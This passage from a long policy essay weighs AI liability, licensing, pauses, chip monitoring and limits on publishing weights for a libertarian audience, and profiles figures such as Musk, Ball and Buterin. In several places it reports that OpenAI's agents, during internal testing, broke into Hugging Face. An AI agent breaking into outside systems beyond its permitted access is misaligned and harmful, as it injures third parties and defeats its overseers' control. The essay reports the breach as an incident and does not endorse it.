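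If he is right, the example shows that liability can be a powerful deterrent, but not that it made anyone safer, because the paused system might have crashed less often than distracted drivers do. The carmakers had also needed a regulator's approval before liability discouraged them, so Germany was using both regulation and liability.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, made roughly that reply on September 17. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agreed that companies should pay for the harm they cause, but denied that this was an argument against regulation. He wrote that aviation has both liability and regulation, and needs both. The investor Mark Cuban told Sacks that somebody would have to pass new liability laws for AI or work out how the old ones apply, and asked whom Sacks would trust to do it.

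Marcus had already argued about this with Hawley at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Hawley said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested Congress simply open the courts to anyone harmed by AI. Altman, also testifying, thought people could already sue under other laws, but said clearer laws would be good. Marcus thought lawsuits would make lawyers rich and be too slow, since a case can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether that was really slower than Congress. He added that companies respond to the threat of a lawsuit long before any verdict, and asked how IBM would like to face a claim for $100 billion.

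Hawley had the stronger argument about speed, at least for companies with $100 billion to lose. Marcus was right that existing law had gaps, and it still does. Marcus says Hawley now supports regulation as well as liability. Teachout also supports both, and wants state attorneys general and private citizens to enforce the law so that capturing one federal agency would not stop enforcement.

Marcus's example of aviation is stronger than he made it sound, because the industry had two kinds of regulation. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled routes and fares, which largely protected the existing airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration set safety rules. In 1978, Congress began to dismantle the controls on routes and fares but kept the safety rules. New airlines entered, fares fell, and flying continued to become safer. A libertarian can regard the Board as a clear case of regulatory capture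 and still support safety inspections.

But safety rules can also keep competitors out. Before a company can sell a new airliner, it has to prove to the government that the plane is safe, which takes years and is very expensive. Two manufacturers make most of the world's large jets.

### Who would pay for compliance?

Erickson's point about fixed costs is correct but incomplete. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs every company $5 million a year. That is less than 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $68 billion, 1% for one that takes in $500 million, and 25% for a start-up that takes in $20 million.

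Most published estimates of compliance costs are for other kinds of rules. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that its AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average "high-risk" system, such as hiring software, priced at about €170,000. A company might need to pay another €3,000 to €7,500 to have the system checked. Neither figure is much help in estimating the cost of testing a frontier model.

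Evidence from privacy law is more worrying. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues estimated in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that Europe's privacy regulation drove about a third of available apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones launched. Some of those apps may have deserved to go, but a fall that large is hard to dismiss. Free-market writers are right to expect similar damage from a rule covering every AI developer.

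However, the privacy regulation applied to almost every company, while the frontier safety laws put their heaviest duties on only a handful. Erickson writes that if approval depends on model size, Anthropic will clear the threshold and start-ups won't. This seems wrong for most start-ups, because a company whose models fall below the threshold wouldn't need approval.

A threshold doesn't protect every small company. A start-up that wants to compete with Anthropic has to train a large model eventually. If the threshold depends on computing power, the start-up may face the full rule before it has sold anything. A revenue threshold would exempt the start-up until it succeeds, but it would also exempt a reckless laboratory with rich investors and no customers. California's law uses both kinds of threshold.

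Small companies can also suffer from a rule that doesn't apply to them. Many build their products on open models that larger companies give away. If a new rule led Meta to stop publishing its models, those companies would have to pay for a closed model, quite possibly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Which rules the large companies opposed

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that most of the largest AI companies should have supported if safety rules were mainly a way to protect them. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it was wrong to cover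 only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

This is fairly good evidence against the simple version of the capture charge. Three of the richest companies fought a rule that spared nearly all their smaller competitors, so they probably expected it to hurt them more than it helped. The evidence is not conclusive, because a company may oppose one bill in the hope of a more convenient one later. OpenAI's proposal to replace the state safety laws with a single federal law could be an example.

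People who oppose regulation have money at stake too. Lonsdale and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that has campaigned against a sponsor of New York's safety law. Olson's theory applies to lobbying against rules as well as for them.

Anthropic's position is harder to judge. It has supported more safety rules than its main competitors, and often accepts the restrictions first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposed a law that would require them, along with testing, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Suppose evaluators cost each company $20 million a year, another invented figure. Because Anthropic is already paying for them, the requirement would raise each competitor's annual costs by $20 million without raising Anthropic's.

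Economists call this raising rivals' costs, which probably describes the risk better than an industry-wide plot does. Amodei could answer that Anthropic's competitors currently have the advantage, because they save the $20 million and leave the public with the extra risk. Both descriptions fit the facts, and under either one, Anthropic's willingness to pay does not show that the law would leave it worse off.

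### What an advocate has to show

To persuade a free-market audience that a rule doesn't favor the largest companies, an advocate should show that it makes those companies do something costly they would not otherwise do, and that it gives them no influence over who may compete with them. The proposals discussed so far differ greatly on these two tests.

| Rule | New cost to the largest companies | Could it keep a competitor out? |
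|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety policy, above a revenue threshold | Small, since most already publish one | Hardly |
| Embedded evaluators | Moderate, but little for Anthropic | Yes, if the incumbents help choose the evaluators |
| Liability for harm | Potentially very large | Not by itself, but compulsory insurance could |
| Approval before release | Delay and testing | Yes, because an official can refuse or stall |
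| Joint slowdown under an antitrust exemption | Slower growth, shared by all members | Yes, if the government binds outsiders to the members' terms |

Publication requirements pass the second test easily but the first only weakly, so they do little to help incumbents but are also a fairly weak safety measure. Liability does best on the first test, which is why Sacks and Kessler like it, although Sacks would have to accept a standard strict enough to cost the companies money. Requiring approval before release protects established companies, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did, even if the officials are honest. An established company can sell its existing models while it waits for approval, but a new one may have nothing else to sell.

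A requirement to admit embedded evaluators could pass both tests if it were better drafted. Under Amodei's plan, a company can admit an evaluator it already knows and trusts. If Congress then required every company to admit METR, a group Sacks considers close to Anthropic would be working inside Anthropic's competitors. Someone with no stake in any frontier company should therefore assign the evaluators, several groups should compete for the work, and the law should punish an evaluator who passes one company's secrets to another.

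An antitrust exemption is the hardest request to defend. One that covered only test results, security flaws and incident reports would give companies little chance to divide up the market, and government lawyers could attend the meetings and publish the minutes. An exemption that let competitors agree on when to release products would fail the second test as soon as it applied to a company that had not joined. Amodei would probably say that only this broader kind can slow the race. Free-market readers would then likely ask why elected officials couldn't set the limit without having the companies negotiate it first.

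## Licensing, pauses and limits on computing power

A government that wanted to control the pace of AI development would need stronger tools than disclosure or liability. It could require companies to get permission before releasing a model, halt the training of more capable models, monitor chips and data centres, or stop developers from publishing a model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model). Many libertarians reject all four measures even if they think AI is dangerous, because each one restrains people who have not yet hurt anybody. They also object to each measure for separate reasons, some of which depend on how large the danger is.

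### Permission before release

In May 2026, when the White House was considering an "FDA for AI", the Cato Institute warned that pre-approval could become a "kill switch" over speech and innovation, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch* (2026). The concern about innovation is mostly that approval would cause delays. Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) points out that federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while AI companies often develop a model in months. But reviews don't have to take that long. The voluntary review in Trump's June order lasts at most 30 days.

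The worry about speech is more specific to AI. An AI regulator with a grudge can hold up a company's product, just as a drug regulator can, but millions of people ask AI products about politics, and Londoño thinks this makes retaliation particularly likely. Another article from the Cato Institute concludes that "AI tools are speech", because they reflect their developers' choices and help users express themselves.

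American courts let the government punish some speech afterwards, such as defamation, but rarely let officials block it in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. The lawyer Marc Friedman (2026), in *Freedom First*, argues that licensing AI development would be a prior restraint, and that anyone who wants a restriction must show it is necessary, narrow and unlikely to concentrate power. The Center for Data Innovation also thinks AI models are more like publications than drugs. As a warning, it cites years of disputes over delays and cuts to books that former national-security officials must submit for government review.

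This argument is strong against an official who judges a model's opinions, but weaker against one who tests only whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, since nobody needs that ability to express a view. Cato's writers would answer that an official can use a narrow test as an excuse. That danger is real, but it makes the dispute partly about whether a court could tell an honest safety finding from a pretext.

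Licensing also has practical problems. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that approval can give the public a false sense of security. Encode quotes a different objection from Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and takes AI risk seriously. She said many of the most concerning risks come from how companies use models internally, so barriers to release would not reduce those risks and would delay outside experts' access to the models. The Hugging Face breach supports her argument, because OpenAI was testing the agents internally when they broke in.

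### The Senate draft of September 2026

Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on September 11 that senators were discussing whether to let the government block the release of AI models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as AI help with nuclear or biological weapons. The commerce secretary might also be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

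The negotiators were two Republicans, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

A free-market reader could like parts of this plan. The duty of care resembles ordinary negligence, and the right to go to court might have helped Anthropic in June. But the Senate plan, as Rozen describes it, seems to leave the lawsuit to the company, which would lose revenue while it waited. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them, the Supreme Court held that the censor must go to court promptly and prove its case. No court has decided whether that rule covers AI models, but Congress could adopt it for them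 anyway. That would remove much of the opportunity for abuse while still letting officials stop a dangerous release.

Safety groups wanted a tougher bill. In a September 16 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked for binding government-set standards, mandatory independent audits, and no override of strong state laws. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

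In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use, which partly addresses Toner's point. A revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, although free-market groups had hoped for that in return for accepting federal rules. This audience would therefore have to accept more regulation than under the Senate draft and would get less in return.

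### A halt to frontier training

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone no matter who builds it, argued in 2026 that only law can prevent extinction. In his view, one company stopping would save nobody because its competitors would carry on, and voluntary promises fail for the same reason. Stopping them all would require a law that binds every company and a treaty that binds every country. Senator Bernie Sanders has since asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

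Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view sees little value in the rules that libertarians accept most easily. Liability deters a company by threatening it with a lawsuit, but after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Disclosure helps only if somebody acts on the information. A company could publish an estimate that its next model has a 10% chance of killing everyone, train the model anyway, and still comply fully with a disclosure law.

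Libertarians reply that a worldwide halt needs a world authority with vast powers. In their book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that nobody be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. One ordinary server holds eight. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of capacity, the server performs about 10²³ operations in a year and would take about a thousand years to reach the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law.

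The limit is set so low because better methods could reduce the computing needed to train a model. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²³ in a little over six years, and one server could train it. To prevent this, an authority would have to search universities, offices and homes, or suppress the research itself. Yudkowsky and Soares would outlaw publishing research on more efficient methods. The authority's powers would have to grow for as long as science advanced, which is a powerful objection to the limit.

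Supporters of a halt can answer that countries already inspect one another's nuclear sites without a world government, and that very few factories can make advanced chips. Both points make a halt more practical for a few years. But North Korea left the nuclear treaty and built a bomb, and by Yudkowsky's argument a halt on AI fails if anyone ever gets around it. A permanent halt might require something close to the universal surveillance that Huemer reluctantly considered.

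In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) doubts that governments would halt AI. He argues that if activists convince Washington that AI will decide humanity's future, the government will develop it for military purposes, as it has with other powerful technologies. He adds that delay helps only if society becomes more competent in the meantime, and he thinks American institutions are getting worse. The Department of War's fight for unrestricted use of Claude fits his first argument fairly well. His second argument leaves out that researchers could use the extra years to learn how to control AI, even under a worse government, although nobody knows how many years they would need.

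### Monitoring chips and data centres

The libertarian objection to government monitoring of chips starts with property rights. If someone owns a computer and harms nobody with it, a libertarian sees no more reason for officials to track it than to track a piano.

The Montana Legislature wrote a version of this idea into law in April 2025 with the *Right to Compute Act*, which draws on the state constitution's protections for property and free expression. The act lets state and local governments restrict the ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". An earlier version of the bill's title mentioned shutdown capabilities for AI-controlled critical infrastructure, but the final law requires only a risk-management policy, which the operator writes after deploying the system.

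Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute defends the law in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). He wants the state to punish bad conduct, not tools, and to bear the burden of proof when it restricts computing. Ohio legislators introduced a similar bill, New Hampshire considered a constitutional amendment, and a national group of conservative legislators adopted a model law.

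The Montana law raises the amount of evidence the state needs to limit computing but does not rule out such limits, so it is a weaker barrier to AI safety rules than its name suggests. It does not limit the federal government. Its list of compelling interests is open-ended, and preventing mass deaths would almost certainly qualify. It also protects only "lawful purposes", and courts would have to decide whether legislators could avoid the law by making a purpose unlawful.

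The most visible effect of Montana's Right to Compute Act so far has been on a local dispute. A company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre in Yellowstone County, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require a county vote on such projects. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) quotes the chair of the county commission as saying, "We don't know what we have the power to do." The act lists preventing nuisances from data centres among the compelling interests that can justify restrictions, so the county probably has some power. Free-market writers often complain that vague rules deter businesses from lawful activity, and the act's vagueness seems to deter officials from lawful regulation in a similar way.

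Most free societies control a few goods before anyone misuses them. In 1946, Congress made all fissile material in the United States government property, and it didn't let private companies own any, even under license, until 1964. Even Thierer accepts controls on uranium. Chips differ because they have many harmless uses, so a nuclear-style license for every owner would be absurd. But a register of owners with tens of thousands of advanced chips, similar to the register of poison buyers that John Stuart Mill defended, would affect only a small number of companies and governments.

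Keeping such a register accurate would be harder than creating it. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known, which suggests that a manufacturer can lose track of its chips and that an inspector probably could too.

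### Restrictions on publishing weights

Libertarians have won a similar dispute before. In the 1990s, the US government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a license to publish it online. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was speech and that the license was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government soon relaxed the rules.

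Model weights may get less protection than source code. The panel relied on the fact that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and nobody reads billions of numbers that way. A court could protect a paper about how a model works, or an essay written with the model's help, without protecting the weights themselves.

Courts have also occasionally set aside the usual rule against prior restraint when the danger was extreme. In 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other people published similar information, which suggests that a ban works only if it comes before the information spreads.

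Free-market readers may also defend open models because they compete with the largest companies and give people an alternative to a model the state can influence. But developers cannot recall weights once they publish them. A rule that covered only models with a proven ability to help make weapons would leave most of that competition in place.

### Could regulation raise the risk of extinction?

Some people who fear extinction also distrust regulation. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, makes its case through short stories. In one, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to work on its trouble recognizing people with facial tattoos. The regulator will not approve the model until she fixes that problem, under a law written before anyone discovered the more serious one.

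In another story, a regulator denies a small group the computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work, while approving huge requests from defence companies that know how to fill in its forms. In a third, the United States bans nearly all AI research after a frightening film. Researchers move abroad, and within a few years the same work is being done in countries that care less about safety. In the last story, a ban on large open models leaves a few companies with a monopoly and enough money to build more powerful systems.

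The essay reasonably argues that people who propose rules should account for such harms, though it doesn't predict that all of them will happen. The story about facial recognition is a good argument against detailed statutory checklists, but a much weaker one against liability or a short disclosure law. The story about foreign research applies to an American ban but not to a treaty that every important country obeys. Yudkowsky would agree that a national ban is not enough, so the essay mainly shows how much his plan depends on an effective treaty.

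### Which objections would yield to evidence

A strict follower of Rothbard would reject all four rules whatever the probabilities, while a follower of Nozick would decide based on the facts. Almost everyone in this audience would refuse, on principle, to let an official block a model because of the opinions in its output. No safety rule needs that power, so an advocate can give it up without losing anything.

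The first measure libertarians should accept is a register of large collections of chips, because a register forbids nothing. They should accept licensing of models, or restrictions on publishing model weights, if there is good evidence that a particular model can help people kill on a large scale and a court can quickly check the decision. Evidence that models are getting more capable in general would not be enough. Many libertarians would still want to know why liability or security rules could not deal with the danger.

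A worldwide halt needs far stronger evidence. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a ten-year halt would lead to 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points to be worth it. If the authority enforcing the halt also had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent world tyranny, and such a tyranny were half as bad as extinction, the required reduction would rise to 3.25 points. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% should then refuse the halt even if it would work perfectly. Someone who puts it at 20% and thinks a halt would remove most of the danger should accept it, unless they believe that no danger could justify giving anyone so much power.

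## Tech libertarians who endorsed AI risk concerns or rules

Speakers who want to persuade libertarians often name well-known people who distrust government and still worry about AI. It helps to check whether each person endorsed rules or only expressed concern. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". The statement proposed no rules, so a libertarian could sign it and still oppose every AI bill in Congress.

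### Libertarians among the early safety advocates

Libertarians were unusually common in the circles where worry about AI began. Much of the early discussion took place on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009. In its 2011 reader survey, about a third of respondents described themselves as libertarian. Peter Thiel, the libertarian investor who co-founded PayPal, was a major early donor to Yudkowsky's institute. But few of these people asked for AI laws at the time.

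One forum writer who is both a libertarian and worried about AI risk has explained why some libertarians now ask for AI rules. On this account, they changed their forecast for AI but kept their low opinion of government. Libertarians who judge rules by their consequences usually oppose regulation because it slows down technology and growth. If they come to believe that AI will probably kill everyone within a decade or two, they want regulation for the same reason. They don't expect officials to catch a dangerous model or understand the technical problem, but they want the delay to give researchers more time to solve it. The writer accepts that this reasoning does little to persuade libertarians who oppose government intervention as a violation of rights.

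The writer also noticed that libertarians who want AI regulation tend to be more pessimistic about AI than other people who want it. A reader pointed out that we should expect this even if libertarians in general are no more pessimistic than anyone else, because people who dislike regulation will ask for it only if they are very frightened. Their pessimism is therefore poor evidence that AI is dangerous, and a libertarian who puts the chance of disaster at 1% may see no reason to follow their example.

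Another reader objected that delay may not achieve much. If governments stop companies from starting large training runs, research on better methods will continue, and companies can prepare to jump ahead when the ban ends. Meanwhile, safety researchers would have no stronger models to test their ideas on. The reader preferred to delay a model's release until it had passed a safety evaluation.

### Elon Musk

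Musk likes small government but doesn't usually argue as a libertarian. Diggit Magazine's *Elon Musk vs. the government* quotes a 2013 interview in which he favored "minimal government interference in the economy" and compared the government's proper role to a referee's. That role leaves room for some rules, since referees enforce them.

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. On August 26, 2024, he wrote that "California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill", calling it a tough decision that would upset some people, as Fortune (2024) reported. He added that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. The bill would probably have applied to xAI, which he founded in 2023.

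Elon Musk's company xAI has since fought other AI laws. Besides its suit over California's training-data law, it sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law meant to prevent AI discrimination in employment and other decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). Neither law is about catastrophes, so these suits don't contradict Musk's support for SB 1047. That spring, xAI agreed to voluntary federal testing of its models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

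By July 2026, however, Musk wanted companies to do most of the checking. He proposed that each leading company give its competitors a week or two of access to a model before releasing it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. The government would act only if a company ignored a flagged problem, because Musk doubts that officials understand the technology well enough to judge it. That month he also praised a plan from Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis for a standards body modeled on FINRA, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*.

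He repeated the peer-review idea in September and said that three or four Chinese companies should join. The tests could check whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons or deliberately deceive, according to International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026). He had also just agreed with Amodei's call to slow down (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026).

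Peer review needs no new agency, and competitors have the skill to find flaws. But they also have a reason to exaggerate those flaws or to copy what they see. If a competitor's complaint can prompt the government to intervene, Stigler would expect competitors to complain too much.

### Vitalik Buterin and Jaan Tallinn

In a November 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put the chance of an AI catastrophe that ends humanity at roughly 10%. He proposed "defensive acceleration", which means developing technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, faster than those that help attackers. He presented it as a pragmatic techno-libertarianism that would accept some government intervention now to prevent a much greater loss of freedom later.

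In January 2025, he added two proposed rules. He would begin with liability, mostly for the people who use AI systems but also for those who build and deploy them. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't shut down one company and spare its competitor.

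That design answers a complaint libertarians made about the Fable export controls, which singled out Anthropic. It does less to address the fear of a world authority, because whoever controls the signatures could switch off most of the industry. Buterin would limit this power to industrial hardware, so it would not affect people with ordinary computers.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, became convinced in 2009 that advanced AI was dangerous after reading Yudkowsky's essays, and he has since become one of the largest donors to AI safety work. He signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. He has said he wants to fund policies including certified data centres, limits on the size of training runs, liability laws and a global off-switch. His example is good evidence that a successful technology founder can support strict rules, but he doesn't seem to present any of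 this as a libertarian argument, so it is weak evidence that a libertarian can.

### Dean Ball

Ball is the clearest case of a libertarian who changed his position. In the summer of 2024 he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and a fierce opponent of SB 1047. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, he complained that the bill let "unelected bureaucrats" write vague guidelines and made developers liable for crimes that other people committed with their models. He expected the bill to gradually kill off open frontier models. He also accused safety advocates of wanting to put themselves in charge of AI.

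After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, Ball said on a Lawfare podcast that one part of it, transparency about safety plans, was "a good idea in general for the industry". He then put forward a proposal with Kokotajlo, a disclosure bill and a plan for private certifiers. By May 2026 he was defending a role for the state in managing catastrophic misuse, while writing in Hyperdimensional, "I am, in most ways that matter for policy, a libertarian".

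His views have changed less than this sequence suggests. He still opposes vague standards and open-ended lawsuits, his main complaints about SB 1047, and still supports the one part of the bill he liked.

Dean Ball does not go as far as supporting pauses or bans, although he told Wiblin that there was an 80% to 90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years. His reason for doubting that it could take over the world draws partly on Hayek. He argues in *2023* that intelligence is different from knowledge. Even a brilliant machine would have to run slow experiments to learn how complicated systems behave, and much of the knowledge it needed would be scattered among people and firms that had never written it down.

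He adds that he too would support banning AI development if he thought an AI system could go from today's knowledge to mature molecular nanotechnology almost overnight. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about what an intelligent machine could do, and new evidence could in principle settle it.

The Hugging Face breach seems to have shifted Ball's view slightly. In May he defined catastrophic risk as human misuse only. In August he cited the breach in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) as a reason to be open to "risks that do not originate with malicious humans". He still wanted collective action to be "as narrow and modest as possible".

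### Tyler Cowen and the economists' statement

Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, coined the term "state capacity libertarianism" in 2020 for the view that free markets also need a capable government. In July 2026 he signed *We Must Act Now*, the statement that Cochrane ridiculed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced it with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates (*We Must Act Now*, 2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories within days.

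The three-paragraph statement says AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the change and build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" so that it complements people and benefits society.

It doesn't mention regulation, licensing or any particular law, and the only risk it names is large-scale job displacement. It isn't proof that Cowen fears an AI catastrophe or wants safety rules.

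The vagueness helped the organizers, because people who would disagree about almost any bill could still sign. On the Cato Institute podcast, the economist Ryan Bourne said that at least two signatories wanted regulators to approve frontier models before release. The economics writer Noah Smith refused to sign until he knew what the actions were (*Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, 2026). Another critic, in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, rewrote the text without the word "steer" and asked leaders to build the ability "to respond quickly and effectively" instead. Many free-market readers could probably sign that version.

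Cowen's other writing shows the limits of his support. A month before he signed, he warned that the Fable export controls could "cripple AI progress". He also has not tied his argument for "perpetual interference" to a bill.

### How many endorsed a law

| | Libertarian in his own words? | Rule he has backed | Where he stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Favors minimal government | SB 1047 | Now wants competitors to review models, with government as a last resort |
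| Buterin | Calls his approach a kind of techno-libertarianism | Liability, and a standby limit on computing power | A limit only if liability is too weak, and only for a year or two |
| Tallinn | Doesn't seem to use the label | A training pause, computing limits and liability | Would accept a global off-switch |
| Ball | Yes | His own disclosure bill, and private certification | No pauses or bans |
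| Cowen | Yes, with a qualifier | No specific law | Some government control, "but not too much" |

Four of the five have backed some kind of binding rule, but only Musk and Ball clearly backed the text of a particular bill. Of those two, only Ball plainly calls himself a libertarian, so an advocate's claim that leading libertarians support AI safety laws applies to roughly one of the five.

### Andreessen, Thiel and Sacks

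The best-known opponents of AI rules disagree about why the rules are bad. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who opposed SB 1047, mostly denies the danger. In a June 2023 essay, he argued that AI is a machine with no desires and, like a toaster, will not come alive and kill people. He applied Yandle's story about Baptists and bootleggers to the safety movement, and wanted start-ups and open models to be free to compete. That October, he wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder".

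The toaster argument is less convincing now, because OpenAI's agents didn't need to hate Hugging Face to break into it. The argument about lost lives is better, but its strength depends on how long a rule delays useful products, and a requirement to publish a safety policy delays them very little.

Thiel wrote in a 2009 essay for Cato that he still called himself a libertarian. In interviews and lectures in 2025, he accepted that AI and other technologies might be dangerous, but he was more afraid of efforts to stop them. Like the libertarian critics of Yudkowsky's treaty, he thought a government strong enough to stop dangerous research everywhere could become a permanent tyranny. He described this in Christian terms, as an Antichrist who takes power by promising safety. This argument against worldwide enforcement hardly applies to an American liability rule.

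Sacks warned in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China in AI and that overregulation could throw away that lead, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). On his figures, a 30-day review of every release would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the lead. The delay wouldn't grow with each model, because every release would be 30 days late and no more. A process as slow as aircraft certification would take several times as long as the whole lead. So Sacks's argument is strong against slow licensing but weak against a short review with a firm deadline.

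### Why an audience may not believe them

Almost everyone in this debate has money or a job at stake. Andreessen and Sacks are technology investors, and Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells software to the government. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. Cowen sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, which he disclosed when he criticized the government for restricting the company's model. One organizer of the economists' statement was on leave at Anthropic, and another worked at METR. Buterin seems to have no comparable tie to a frontier company, so he is useful to cite even though his proposals are harder to accept.

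Ball joined OpenAI in June 2026 to lead a team on frontier policy and the company's governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI asked Congress for a federal law the same month. The job can't explain the views he published in the two years before he joined, but a skeptical reader has good reason to discount what he has written since.

Musk's rivalries make him the hardest to assess. In spring 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that AI could kill everyone, while running a for-profit competitor. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that many people might not want "to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands". He lost the case. Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) reports that in July he conceded Anthropic was the leader in AI. His peer-review plan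 would suit him well, because a company that is behind has the most to learn from two weeks with its rivals' models.

Musk also has a financial reason to oppose a slowdown. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). A slowdown could reduce what they pay, so his support for one in September is not obviously self-serving.

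Converts also face suspicion about their allegiances, which disclosure can't fix. Ball complains that people explain his views by calling him a "closet Democrat" or a "closet EA", a reference to effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much AI safety funding. If supporting any rule proves that someone has stopped being a libertarian, then no libertarian can support one. Critics of industry distrust Ball as well, and the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) profiles him as one of the villains.

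A speaker can quote Ball's whole record, including his 2024 attack on SB 1047. That attack may win more of the audience's trust than anything he has written since, because it shows that he shared their suspicions of the safety movement before he came to support a disclosure law.

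## What surveys and experiments show about persuading this audience

Quoting Ball's attack on SB 1047 may well help with a libertarian audience, but that is a guess, because nobody seems to have published an experiment testing AI safety arguments on libertarians. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of libertarians' values, experiments with climate messages aimed at Republicans, and tests of AI messages on other audiences.

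### Who libertarians are

Estimates of how many Americans are libertarians vary with the definition. In 2014, Pew found that 11% described themselves as libertarian and knew what the word meant, although 41% of that group thought government regulation of business was necessary to protect the public interest. The Public Religion Research Institute, which asked about policies instead of labels, counted 7% as consistent libertarians in 2013. The Libertarian Party's presidential candidates won 1.2% of the vote in 2020 and 0.4% in 2024.

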